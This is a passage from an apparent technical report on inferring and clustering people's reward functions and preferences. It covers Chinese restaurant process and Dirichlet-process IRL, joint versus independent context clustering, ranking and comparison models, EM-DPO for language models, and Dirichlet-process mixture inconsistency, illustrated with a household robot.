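The model doesn't use the order of the steps, so a switch can happen at any moment, regardless of the previous step. Suppose 30 of Ana's steps are assigned to the kettle and 10 to the bathroom, and one more step in the hallway fits both equally well. The CRP gives odds of 3 to 1 for the kettle, even if the steps just before and after were on the way to the bathroom. A model in which Ana keeps her current subgoal with probability 0.9 at each step, and otherwise switches to the other, would give odds of 81 to 1 for the bathroom.

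A subgoal also can't represent a constraint such as staying out of the nursery while the baby sleeps. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints Using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds constraints that apply during only part of a demonstration, and infers them from a single demonstration.

*Nonparametric bayesian reward segmentation for skill discovery using inverse reinforcement learning* (Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris, 2015) divides recordings into longer segments, each with its own reward function. It uses a beta process, which gives each recording a subset of a shared, unlimited library of reward functions. In the standard version, the fourth recording has a probability of 2/4 of including a reward function that two of the first three used, and it adds α/4 new ones on average. A recording can thus include both "tidy the kitchen" and "do the laundry", whereas trajectory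 clustering would assign it to just one cluster. Within a recording, a switch can come at any step, with a probability that depends on the current reward function. *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues, 2020) builds on this by turning the segments into options, reusable pieces of behaviour with their own starting and stopping conditions.

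With the sticky hidden Markov model, the robot can follow changes of reward as they happen by adapting an update that Ren and colleagues use for changes in how the world responds to actions. Let b(j) be the probability of reward function j before the latest action a in state s, and ρ_jk the probability of switching from j to k. Then

b′(k) ∝ P(a | s, θ_k) × Σ_j b(j) ρ_jk.

Suppose Ana has an everyday reward function and a guest reward function, and keeps the current one with probability 0.9 at each step. After a long everyday stretch in which each action was four times as likely under the everyday reward function, the probability that she is using the guest one is about 4%. Then guests arrive, and her actions become four times as likely under the guest reward function. The probability rises to 37% after one action, 72% after two and 89% after three. If the model allowed no switches, it would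 take twenty guest actions to return to even odds after twenty everyday ones.

The model assumes that the chance of a switch doesn't depend on how long the current reward function has lasted. Under this assumption, guests who have stayed five hours are no more likely to leave in the next hour than guests who have just arrived. Switches may also have a visible cause. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) gives the example of a driver on the way to lunch who changes route when a highway toll comes into effect. A model that doesn't include the toll would treat this switch as random.

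Ren and colleagues also delete contexts that take up less than a chosen share of the time in the long run. This removes spurious contexts but could remove real ones too. If Ana has guests for five hours a month, a 1% threshold would delete the reward function for guests.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Fixed in advance | Main work per step | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | Number of clusters | A full IRL problem for each cluster | Stuck in a poor grouping |
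| CRP with gradient steps | α and the prior over weights | Planning and one gradient step for each cluster | Small extra clusters for unusual recordings |
| Maximum-entropy multi-task IRL | Maximum number of clusters | A joint gradient step for weights and assignments | Occasionally merges everything |
| Hypothesis pruning | α and the cutoff | Extending and scoring each grouping on the list | Drops the correct grouping for good |
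| Subgoal clustering | α and the possible subgoals | Reassigning single steps, with planning done beforehand | Assigns ambiguous steps to the largest cluster |
| Beta-process segmentation | Priors over reward functions and switches | Redrawing segments and refitting their rewards | A misplaced boundary mixes evidence about two rewards |
| Sticky hidden Markov model | Priors over switching and often a maximum number of contexts | Updating the probability of each context | Reacts late if too sticky, switches too often if not sticky enough |

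## Clustering rewards separately from the workings of the environment

The clusters in the earlier sections describe only what people want. A robot in a new home also has to learn how things work there, such as whether the drawers open with a push or a handle. The transition function of a Markov decision process describes this, and it can recur from home to home just as a reward function can. Franklin and Frank asked whether a context should have separate cluster labels for its reward function and for how actions work there, which they call independent clustering, or a single label for both, which they call joint clustering.

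Their example is a musician who knows a song on the piano and picks up a guitar. The goal, a sequence of notes, stays the same, but the movements that produce the notes are completely different. Joint clustering puts the guitar in a new cluster, so the musician would have to learn the song again.

Franklin and Frank's agents get a reward of 1 when they reach a hidden goal and 0 everywhere else, so they are not value learners and never have to infer anyone's wishes from behaviour. The choice between one label and two still carries over to value learning, as does the Chinese restaurant process (CRP) prior for each label, but the likelihood needs more care.

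### One label or two

The agents move around a grid by pressing keys, and they have to learn which key moves them in which direction. Let φ_k(a, A) be the probability, in cluster k, that key a produces movement A. Let R_k(x, A) be the probability of a reward for making movement A from place x. For a single step, the independent agent scores its two labels separately:

L(D | mapping cluster k) = φ_k(a, A)

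L(D | reward cluster k) = R_k(x, A).

The joint agent scores its one label by the product:

L(D | k) = φ_k(a, A) × R_k(x, A).

A third agent, the "flat" one, gives every context its own cluster and reuses nothing.

Suppose the household robot has visited eight homes. Six have drawers with handles, and five of those households keep mugs by the kettle while one uses the high cupboard. The other two homes have push-open drawers, and both households use the high cupboard. The robot enters a ninth home, opens one drawer and finds that it needs a push. The independent model ignores the drawer when it predicts where the mugs go. With α = 1, it assigns a probability of 56% to the kettle cluster, 33% to the cupboard cluster and 11% to a new reward function.

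The joint model has three clusters, and the drawer rules out the two with handles. If a new cluster is equally likely to have either kind of drawer, the remaining weights are 2 for the push-and-cupboard cluster and 0.5 for a new one. The model therefore gives 80% to the high cupboard reward function and 20% to a new one. This confident prediction about mugs is based on the drawers in two homes. The link between drawers and mugs could be real, for example if push-open drawers are common in new flats and people who choose new flats like clear counters, or it could be a coincidence.

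When a robot learns by watching people, the likelihood doesn't split as neatly into reward and transition parts, because the softmax formula uses the optimal values Q*, which depend on both. If Dev leaves his mugs on the counter, he may like them there, or his cupboard door may stick. A robot that knows about the door can allow for it when it plans, and can then cluster the rewards on their own. Otherwise, it has to score each combination of reward cluster and transition cluster, although it can still use a separate CRP prior for each label.

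### Where each agent does better

In the first simulation, the agents searched for a hidden goal on a 6 × 6 grid. There were two possible goals and two possible key mappings, and each of the four contexts had a different combination. An agent spent four trials in each context, starting from a random place each time. In the second simulation there were four goals and four mappings across eight contexts, and every mapping always came with the same goal. Franklin and Frank ran each agent on 150 random versions of both tasks, with α = 1. The table shows the average number of steps needed to complete all the trials:

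| Task | Independent | Joint | No clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four contexts, every combination different | 205 | 267 | 264 |
| Eight contexts, each combination used twice | 442 | 384 | 526 |

In the first task, the joint agent did no better than the agent without clusters, because the two contexts that share each mapping always have different goals. When the joint agent recognises a mapping from an earlier context, it expects the same goal as before, and this is always wrong. In the second task, the same inference is always correct.

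Mistakes compound in the six-room task because a wrong door sends the agent back to the start. Each room has three doors, and the correct one is always in the same place, but the key mapping changes after the second and fourth rooms. The agent without clusters took 4.5 times as many steps as the independent agent, but only 1.9 times as many as the joint agent.

The number of rooms each agent has to cross explains most of this. An agent that has to find the right door by trial and error makes one mistake on average, and a mistake in room k wastes k crossings. The independent agent searches only in the first room, so it makes about 6 + 1 = 7 crossings. The joint agent treats each new mapping as a new cluster and searches again in rooms 1, 3 and 5, so it makes about 6 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 15. An agent without clusters searches in every room and makes about 27 crossings, which is 3.9 times as many as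 the independent agent and 1.8 times as many as the joint agent. These ratios are close to the 4.5 and 1.9 in the simulation, where the agents also had to learn the keys.

When Franklin and Frank enlarged the rooms or added more, up to 27 in total, the joint agent's performance worsened faster than the independent agent's. They note that they could have built a task with the opposite result, for example by making each mapping predict a different door.

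### What the first action reveals

The joint agent almost always infers the goal from the keys rather than the reverse, because it learns about the keys first. In the first simulation, an agent's first action in a new context gives it 2 bits of information about the mapping, since it shows which of four directions that key produces. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.) The action gives it only 0.07 bits about the reward, because most squares are empty and finding another empty one reveals little about where the goal is. By the time the joint agent has any real evidence about the reward, it has largely chosen a cluster based on the mapping.

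A robot that watches people would face a smaller gap. In the example with Farah, members of cluster A use the counter 90% of the time and members of cluster B 20%. If the two clusters are equally likely, one observed choice provides an average of 0.40 bits about which cluster is correct, nearly six times as much as the agent's first step on the grid. People who know what they want also go straight to it, whereas Franklin and Frank's agents have to find the goal by chance. Joint clustering would still let the drawers influence the robot's first guess, but a few observations of the household could correct that guess.

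### How strong the link has to be

The simulations depend on particular grids and ways of exploring. To get a more general answer, Franklin and Frank asked how well the CRP alone predicts the next context's cluster. If it gave the correct cluster probability q, the loss is −log₂ q bits, so the loss is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and 2 bits for 25%. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

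By this measure, the CRP can do worse than chance. Suppose four reward functions are equally common, and the first twenty homes fall into clusters of 8, 5, 4 and 3. With α = 1, the CRP's average loss for the next home is 2.17 bits, whereas guessing 25% for each cluster gives a loss of exactly 2 bits. The CRP's loss is higher because it treats accidental differences in cluster size as real and reserves some probability for a new cluster. If one reward function accounts for 85% of homes and the others for 5% each, and the counts are 17, 1, 1 and 1, the CRP's average loss is only 0.92 bits. Franklin and Frank found more generally that the prior helps when contexts are predictable and can hurt when they aren't. The comparison favors the uniform guess a little, because that guess requires a complete list of the clusters in advance.

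The choice between joint and independent clustering depends on the mutual information between rewards and transitions,

I(R; T) = Σ P(R, T) log₂ [P(R, T) / (P(R) P(T))],

where the sum runs over all combinations. It measures how many bits one of them reveals about the other on average, and it is 0 if they are unrelated. With unlimited experience, joint clustering can't do worse, because knowing the transitions never increases the average uncertainty about the rewards. An agent would eventually learn that there is no link and lose nothing by having looked for one.

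With limited experience, looking for a link between rewards and transitions can make predictions less accurate. The joint model estimates how common each reward function is separately for each kind of transition, so it bases each estimate on fewer contexts. Franklin and Frank tested this on sequences of twenty contexts with two reward functions and two transition functions, gradually strengthening the link between them. Independent clustering predicted the rewards better until the mutual information reached about 0.2 bits. The mutual information is 0.12 bits if the transition function indicates the correct reward function 70% of the time, and 0.28 bits if it does so 80% of the time. A robot that has seen only twenty homes should therefore use a link only if it is fairly strong.

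Joint clustering needs a stronger link between transitions and rewards when the agent sometimes misidentifies the transitions. In another test, twenty contexts shared one reward function and one transition function, and three more each had their own pair, so the transitions determined the rewards completely. Franklin and Frank then made the agent mistake a transition function for an unfamiliar one with some probability. Joint clustering did better than separate clustering until that probability reached 71%. When they shifted one of the two sequences of functions by one place, which reduced the mutual information between transitions and rewards from 0.77 to 0.52 bits, the threshold fell to 33%.

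They compare independent clustering to a naive Bayes classifier, which often does well with little data because it ignores the relationships between its inputs. Both methods introduce a systematic error, but their estimates vary less from sample to sample.

### An agent that weighs both models

A robot won't usually know in advance whether drawers say anything about mugs. Franklin and Frank therefore built an agent that runs both models and weights each by how well it has predicted the rewards so far:

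w_m ∝ P(m) × Π P(r_t | m),

where m is the independent or the joint model, P(m) is its prior probability and r_t is the reward at time t. At the start of each trial, the agent picks one of the models at random according to these weights and follows its policy.

Suppose, for example, that the two models start with equal weight in the ninth home, and that a new reward function is equally likely to favour the kettle or the cupboard. The independent model then gives the kettle a total probability of 61%, and the joint model gives it 10%. If the household wants its mugs by the kettle, the independent model's weight rises from 50% to 86%. If the household prefers the cupboard, the joint model's weight rises from 50% to 70%.

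In the first simulation, the weighing agent took 235 steps, compared with 205 for the independent agent and 267 for the joint one. In the second, it took 418, compared with 442 for the independent agent and 384 for the joint one. It came second both times. Franklin and Frank recommend it as a safeguard for an agent that doesn't know what kind of task it will face.

This protection didn't depend much on learning, though. An agent that chose a model by coin toss before the first trial and kept it throughout would average 236 steps in the first task and 413 in the second, about the same as the weighing agent. The weights moved towards the better model over time, so the tasks may have been too short for this to help. A simpler version of the weighing agent, which adjusts the weights by the error in each reward prediction, took 237 and 419 steps.

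*Hierarchical clustering optimizes the tradeoff between compositionality and expressivity of task structures* (Liu and Frank, 2022) describes an agent that doesn't have to choose between the models. It learns a shared set of reward and transition functions with a hierarchical Dirichlet process, and uses an ordinary Dirichlet process to learn which combinations recur. The household robot could then expect push-open drawers and high cupboards to occur together, and still reuse the kettle reward function if it suited the ninth household.

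### Do people cluster contexts?

The idea that learners group contexts with a CRP comes partly from research on animals. If an animal learns in one box that a cue predicts food, and then learns in a second box that it no longer does, the animal stops responding to the cue. When it returns to the first box, it responds again. Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010) explain this in *Context, Learning, and Extinction* by supposing that the animal assigns the two phases to different hidden causes, with a CRP prior over the causes. The second phase starts a new cluster, so it doesn't erase what the animal learned in the first phase.

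Young animals, and animals whose hippocampus was damaged before training, don't show this dependence on context. Gershman and colleagues suggest that these animals have a limited capacity to infer new causes, which in this report's terms means that they make wrong merges.

Collins and Frank (2013) applied similar reasoning to people in *Cognitive Control Over Learning*, with a model in which the learner decides whether to reuse a set of rules in a new context or create another. Collins, Cavanagh and Frank later found signals of these rule sets in people's brain activity that predicted how well people transferred rules to new contexts. In both models the learner reuses a set of rules as a whole, which amounts to joint clustering.

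Franklin and Frank (2020) tested whether people can also reuse the parts separately, in *Generalizing to generalize*. They recruited people online to steer a circle through a 6 × 6 grid to one of several lettered goals, only one of which paid a reward. The colour of the circle and the goals indicated the context. In some contexts the left-hand keys moved the circle, in others the right-hand keys, and each hand had its own mapping. After training, new colours appeared without warning. The three experiments differed in how closely the keys and the goals were linked, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the keys determine the goal:

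| Experiment | People analysed | Link between keys and goals | How people generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129 | 1.0 | Jointly |
| 2 | 114 | 0.16 | Independently |
| 3 | 115 | 0.3 | A mixture |

In the first experiment, two training contexts shared one mapping and one goal, and a third had the other mapping and the other goal. For the new colours, one group kept the same pairings of mapping and goal, and another had them reversed. The odds of choosing the correct goal were about 1.5 times as high in the group that kept the pairings (95% interval 1.2 to 1.9), whereas independent clustering predicts no difference between the groups.

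In the second experiment, seven training contexts combined two mappings with four goals. Goal A was correct in three contexts, B in two, and C and D in one each. On the first trial with a new colour, people chose A 31% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and they favoured it whichever keys they were using. They were also more accurate in a new context that rewarded A than in one that rewarded B, even though both goals had been equally common with those keys.

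The third experiment showed both effects. People did better with the goal that was more common overall when the keys gave no reason to prefer it. When both goals were equally common overall, people did better with the one that matched the keys. The evidence for this second effect was weaker, with a 95% interval that barely excluded zero.

People thus seem to adjust how they generalise based on their experience, much as the weighing agent does. Franklin and Frank mention that memory could also explain the results. The second experiment had the most contexts and goals, and joint clustering requires people to remember more combinations, so they may have dropped it because the task was harder. Each person also had only two to four trials that could distinguish the models. The mixture in the third experiment could therefore come from individuals who combine both strategies or from two groups that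 each use one, although Franklin and Frank didn't find the negative relationship between the two effects that separate groups would produce. They also excluded about a third of the participants in the first experiment and a quarter in the others, mostly for poor performance.

The results only partly support the CRP itself. If people in the second experiment had chosen goals in proportion to their probabilities under the CRP with α = 1, they would have picked A 41% of the time, B 28%, and C and D 16% each. Their preference for A was weaker than that, and they showed no sign of preferring B to C or D. People's learning also depends heavily on the order in which they meet contexts, which the CRP, as an exchangeable prior, doesn't allow for.

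People generalised even when it didn't help them. In the second and third experiments, a simulated agent that learned each context from scratch earned more than any of the clustering agents. *Spontaneous Task Structure Formation Results in a Cost to Incidental Memory* likewise reports that people build sets of rules even when there is no benefit, and that they remember less about the objects in the task as a result.

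The experimenters chose which goals were rewarded, so these studies show how people guess where a reward is, but not whether people's own preferences fall into clusters. They do suggest a complication for a robot that learns by watching people, because someone who has just moved may put mugs where they were in the old kitchen before finding out what works in the new one. A robot that treats those first placements as settled preferences could assign the new kitchen to the old one's cluster too early.

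## Clustering people by their comparisons and rankings

The robot could ask the members of a new household which of two arrangements they prefer, instead of watching them. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the rewards of the two options, so the robot can skip the slowest step of the earlier methods, which is planning for every candidate reward function. It has to plan only when it acts on the rewards. If a new person is equally likely to be like Ana or Ben, a single answer of "kettle, not drawer" raises the probability that they are like Ana to 92%.

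Each person usually provides little data, though. In most of the experiments below, each person gives fewer than a hundred answers, and in one experiment they give only one. These methods also treat each person as a single context, so they can't detect that Ana wants different things in the kitchen and the bedroom.

### Rankings around a consensus

Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, use a Dirichlet process to cluster people who rank the same items. Each cluster has a consensus ranking ρ, and its members' own rankings R scatter around it:

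P(R | ρ, λ) = exp(−(λ/n) d(R, ρ)) / Z(λ).

Here n is the number of items, d is a distance between rankings, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ is the precision, which is high when members agree closely. (The paper uses α for the precision and ψ for the concentration parameter, which this report calls α.) One possible distance, the footrule, adds up how many places each item has moved.

Suppose the consensus ranking in Ana's cluster is kettle, drawer, cupboard, with λ = 3. A member gives this ranking with probability 75%. The two rankings that swap neighbouring items each have probability 10%, and the other three each have probability 1.4%.

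Under a new cluster, every ranking of n places has probability 1/n!, whatever the precision, because the base distribution makes all consensus rankings equally likely. The distance from R to ρ is the same as from ρ to R, so the probabilities of one ranking under every possible consensus add up to 1, and their average is 1/n!. With three places, this is 1/6.

Hana ranks the drawer first, the kettle second and the cupboard last. If Ana's cluster has six members, Ben's has three with the opposite consensus and the same precision, and α = 1, the weights are 6 × 0.102 for Ana's cluster, 3 × 0.014 for Ben's and 1 × 0.167 for a new one. Hana therefore belongs to Ana's cluster with probability 75%, to Ben's with 5% and to a new one with 20%.

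In each pass, the sampler proposes small changes to the consensus rankings and precisions, accepts or rejects them by the Metropolis-Hastings rule, and then reassigns each person with the calculation above. If Hana gets a new cluster, the sampler draws that cluster's consensus ranking from rankings close to her own. This makes it much easier to open new clusters than in DPM-BIRL, which draws a new cluster's reward function from the prior.

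When people have ranked only some items or answered a few comparisons, the sampler also fills in a complete ranking for each person that is consistent with their answers. This can slow the sampler down. Suppose someone has answered nothing, and Ana's and Ben's clusters are equally large, so the person should spend half the time in each. The sampler fills in a ranking typical of the person's current cluster, then uses that ranking to reassign them, so they usually stay in the same cluster. With three places and no new clusters, they would move in only about 8% of passes, and with thirty items far more rarely.

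A consensus ranking also contains less information than a reward function. It shows that Ana prefers the drawer to the cupboard, but not by how much, so the robot can't calculate the expected loss from a wrong merge. Zuccato and colleagues mention an earlier Dirichlet process mixture by Caron, Teh and Murphy (2014) that does use scores and builds on the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person picks a favourite by softmax, then repeats this with the remaining items. Zuccato and colleagues object that people may not produce rankings this way, and that the model is less sensitive to differences near the bottom of the list.

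### Finding three clusters, and two kinds of film viewer

To test their method, Zuccato and colleagues simulated 100 people ranking 30 items, in three clusters of 50, 25 and 25 people. In one version, the method received each person's top-ranked items, eight on average. In the other, it received about 30 of the 435 possible comparisons per person. They compared it with a finite mixture of Mallows models, fitted with two to six clusters. For the mixture, they plotted how far people were from their cluster's consensus and looked for an "elbow", the point after which extra clusters bring little improvement.

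| Data | Correct number: Dirichlet process | Correct number: finite mixture | Finite mixture: no clear elbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top eight items | 28 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Thirty comparisons | 26 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The Dirichlet process's advantage comes entirely from choosing the number of clusters. In the datasets where it chose three clusters, its ARI was 0.853 for top-eight lists and 0.792 for comparisons. A finite mixture set to three clusters scored 0.850 and 0.791. Reading an elbow by eye is a weak way to choose the number, and a formal criterion might have narrowed the gap. The simulated people followed the Mallows model exactly, which real people may not.

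The researchers set α to 0.025. With 100 people, this gives a prior probability of 88% that everyone belongs to one cluster, so finding more than one cluster required evidence that outweighed this strong bias toward merging.

A test on real people used film ratings from MovieLens, reduced to 206 users and 50 films. One rating per user was deleted to hide the order of two films, which the model then had to predict. For the finite mixture, the elbow could have been at two, six or eight clusters. The Dirichlet process gave two clusters a posterior probability of about 98%, although its prior, with α = 0.007, gave 96% to a single cluster.

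Even so, the standard procedure for combining the sampled groupings into one failed to divide the users into two meaningful clusters. The researchers switched to two other procedures, which grouped all but 8 of the 206 users the same way. In the grouping the researchers kept, one cluster had an average age of 32 and was about 30% women. The other had an average age of 26, was about 12% women and included more students.

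The model gave the correct order of the two films an average probability of 68%, and so did a finite mixture with two clusters. Since the researchers don't report the figure for a single cluster, the test doesn't show whether clustering improved the predictions.

### A threshold instead of a prior

A method can also leave the number of groups open without a CRP. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) aims to serve one new user by drawing on comparisons that other people have already made. The method estimates everyone's feature weights with the Bradley-Terry model and attaches a confidence interval to each estimate. The groups then depend on a threshold γ̂, chosen by the modeller, for how similar another person must be before their answers count as evidence about the new user.

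The width of the confidence interval depends on the feature we learn least about from the person's answers. If Carla has answered 200 questions about mugs and none about towels, her interval stays wide, so it is hard to tell whether she is similar to anyone.

Liu and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss from acting on the pooled estimate is at most

√d (1 + γ̂√N₁) / √λ₂.

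Here d is the number of features, N₁ is the number of pooled answers from people whose preferences actually differ from the new user's, and λ₂ measures how much information the pooled answers give about the least-covered direction. Suppose pooling raises λ₂ tenfold. If everyone in the pool agrees with the new user, the bound falls by a factor of 3.2. If γ̂ = 0.1 and 100 of the answers come from people who disagree, it falls by a factor of only 1.6. With 1,000 such answers, the bound is higher than it would be without pooling. A small enough threshold excludes the people who disagree, but also some who agree.

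An extension of the method asks the new user questions about whatever the pooled data cover worst. If the robot has hundreds of answers about mugs and hardly any about towels, it asks about towels. Liu and colleagues prove that when the data are very unbalanced, one such answer can be worth up to d existing answers.

They tested both versions on synthetic data and on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Without extra questions, the loss was 61% lower than with K-means, a standard clustering method that needs the number of clusters in advance. With 500 rounds of questions, the loss was 58% lower than with random questions.

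### A limit that the deployer sets

Sometimes the number of groups has to be small for reasons unrelated to what people want. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, and a separate policy for every patient would multiply this work. PREC, the method in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), therefore lets the deployer choose the number of reward functions, K. ICML 2026 lists the paper under the title *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*.

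PREC learns from clips of robot movement that users label good or bad. Before using any labels, it trains a network shared by all users to predict how the robot's state will change, which produces a compact description of the movements. It then uses EM to assign users to clusters and fit a reward function for each cluster. Every user belongs to one cluster, but their labels also count a little when fitting the other clusters' reward functions. This "leak" keeps the reward function of a cluster with two or three members from fitting those members' mistakes.

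Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking or running robots with 30 scripted users that gave different weights to qualities such as stability and energy efficiency. They evaluated the clusters with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when users are much nearer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. With two clusters, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62. With five, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27. The alternatives estimated each user's preferences separately before clustering, and 50 labels were often too few for that.

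With accurate labels, three or five reward functions gave users higher utility than one for everybody or one for each user, both on average and for the worst-off 30%. This largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. The leak raised average utility for all four robots when PREC had its shared network, but lowered it for two of them without that network. One row of the comparison must contain an error, because its geometric mean utility (0.421) is higher than its ordinary mean (0.413).

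*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), sets only a maximum. The method assumes that people largely agree on what promotes a value such as safety or comfort, but give these values different weights. It learns a shared reward function for each value and a set of weights for each cluster, and discards clusters that nobody uses. To choose among solutions, it tries to minimise

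(1 − fit) / (1 + distinctness).

Fit is the average share of a person's comparisons that their cluster's weights reproduce. Distinctness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree. Suppose two clusters have a fit of 90% and a distinctness of 20%, which gives a score of 0.083. A third cluster that raises fit to 91% but lowers distinctness to 5% worsens the score to 0.086, so it isn't worth adding. If it raised fit to 93% instead, the score would improve to 0.067 and the cluster would be worth adding.

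In a simulated fire rescue with five true sets of weights, the method found four clusters in eight runs and five in two, with an average fit of 97%. In a driving task with 14 sets of weights, it found only four to six clusters, though the limit was 15. Many of these merges count as errors under ARI, but the clusters still reproduced 91% of the comparisons, evidently because some of the 14 simulated groups had nearly the same preferences.

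### Groups that two-way votes can't reveal

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, cluster the people whose comparisons train language models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward of an answer y to a prompt x is implicit in how much more likely training has made it:

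r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π₀ is the model before this training, π is the model after it, and β is a scaling constant. (A term that depends only on the prompt cancels in comparisons.) Each cluster therefore has its own language model.

Their algorithm, EM-DPO, alternates between the same two steps as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' EM, but clusters people instead of trajectories. Its M step retrains each cluster's language model, weighting every person's answers by the probability that they belong to that cluster. The starting groups come from K-means. The user must choose the number of clusters, for example by checking different values against detailed answers from a small, varied group of people. Four clusters did best on this check in both of their tests, although one test had only three types of person. A person's cluster probabilities are the same for every prompt, whereas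 some other mixtures let them vary.

EM-DPO can fail even with unlimited data if each person makes only one two-way comparison. Suppose a company surveys millions of people about where mugs should go, and their rewards for the kettle, drawer and cupboard follow one of these patterns:

| Population | Every two-way vote | First choice among all three: kettle, drawer, cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Half have rewards 2, 0, −2 and half have −2, 0, 2 | 50/50 | 44%, 12%, 44% |
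| Half have rewards −1, 2, −1 and half have 1, −2, 1 | 50/50 | 27%, 47%, 27% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50/50 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

In the first two populations, each half's rewards are the negative of the other's, so their votes cancel on every pair. The three populations need different robots, but we can't tell them apart from single two-way votes, however many we collect. A Dirichlet process wouldn't help, because the data would leave its prior odds between the populations unchanged.

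A single choice among three options does distinguish these populations. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an econometrics theorem showing that such choices can, in principle, identify the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of features, that the options vary enough, that the options people see don't depend on their preferences, and that extreme preferences are rare enough.

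Chidambaram and colleagues also suggest that two-way comparisons are insufficient however many each person makes, as long as the number is finite, but their proof covers only one comparison per person. In the example, two per person are enough to tell the three populations apart. If the company asks everyone to choose between kettle and drawer twice, people repeat their answer 79% of the time in the first population, 91% in the second and 50% in the third. These figures assume that the random parts of a person's two answers are independent, which is doubtful if people remember what they said the first time.

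The researchers tested the idea on simulated people of three personality types, two of which had exactly opposite preferences. Each person gave one answer. For each of the two opposite types, EM-DPO's best model predicted 58% of comparisons correctly with three-way choices, up from 52% and 55% with two-way choices. For the third type, accuracy fell from 65% to 63%. The improvement is small, and some of it may come from a choice among three options carrying more information than a choice between two. Models trained with the true types and much more data reached 71 to 77%.

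### Serving someone whose group is unknown

A chatbot often has to answer before the user's group is known. For this case, Chidambaram and colleagues train a single model to minimise the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses when the chatbot uses this shared model instead of the group's own.

Suppose a mug could belong to Ana or Ben, and both have their original rewards. The kettle has a regret of 0 for Ana and 4 for Ben, the cupboard has 4 for Ana and 0 for Ben, and the drawer has 1.5 for each. The regret rule therefore selects the drawer. Maximising the average reward also selects the drawer when the two owners are equally likely, but the regret rule ignores how common each group is. If 99 of 100 households are like Ana's and each has one mug to place, maximising the average reward selects the kettle, for a total loss of 4. The regret rule still selects the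 drawer, for a total loss of 150.

This protects minorities, but it also makes needless splits more harmful, because the rule protects a small spurious group with strange preferences as much as any real one.

In a test based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, the largest regret was 1.73 with this rule and 3.18 with a single model trained on everyone's answers. In the personality test, the figures were 3.44 and 4.14.

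*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues for the average reward instead. In one of its experiments, simulated users of three types keep voting on a pair of answers until all three agree, and only that vote becomes training data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a unanimous vote favours one answer over the other are the product of the individual odds, so they depend on the sum of everyone's reward differences. For the kettle against the drawer, Ana's difference is 1.5 and Ben's is −2.5, so the sum is −1 and a unanimous vote favours the drawer 73% of the time. The method requires knowing everyone's type and having all of them judge the same pairs.

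A brief literature search in October 2026 found no language-model reward system with a Dirichlet process prior over reward functions, but one may exist. One obstacle is that EM-DPO keeps a separate language model for each group, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of groups, and a CRP sampler would have to keep proposing new groups. A shared network with a small separate part for each cluster, as in PREC, would need less memory. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses no explicit clusters and studies whether a single model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of their choices.

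## When the recovered clusters are not the true ones

A robot can find the right number of clusters but assign the wrong members to them, or it can assign the members correctly but infer the wrong reward functions. Katupilla and Lakshminath had both problems, the first with three experts and the second with two. More data or a better sampler might have helped in those cases, but other errors persist even with unlimited data and perfect sampling.

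### Why small extra clusters persist

With a fixed α, the posterior may never settle on the true number of reward functions, even if only a few exist and the robot visits more and more homes. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) proved that when numbers drawn from a single normal distribution are clustered with a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions, the posterior probability of one cluster, the correct answer, goes to 0 as the amount of data grows.

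An example with households shows why. Suppose all homes share one reward function, under which people use the counter half the time, and the robot sees four choices in each home. With α = 1 and 100 homes, the Chinese restaurant process makes putting every home in one cluster 99 times as probable as putting only Farah's home in a cluster of its own. But any of the 100 homes could be the exception, so together these partitions are 100/99 times as probable as the single cluster. With 10,000 homes, the ratio is 10,000/9,999. However many homes there are, a single cluster is never more probable under the prior than a single cluster plus one stray home.

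The data don't settle the matter either. If a new cluster's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, each possible count of counter choices, from none to four, has a probability of 1/5. Four identical choices are 3.2 times as probable from a home in its own cluster as from one in the shared cluster. This ratio is 0.8 for a 3-to-1 split and 0.53 for an even split. Its average, weighted by how often each outcome occurs in the shared cluster, is exactly 1. The odds of one stray against none therefore stay near 1 to 1, however many homes the robot visits. Pairs of strays that share a cluster add 1/2 to these odds, groups of three add 1/3, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

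In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison extended the result to many other models, though they proved only that the probability of the true number doesn't approach 1. If the base distribution is continuous, the theorem covers any discrete data for which at least one outcome is possible under every parameter value. The softmax gives every action some probability under every reward function, so trajectories of a fixed length meet this condition. Switching to a Pitman-Yor process with a positive discount doesn't remove the inconsistency.

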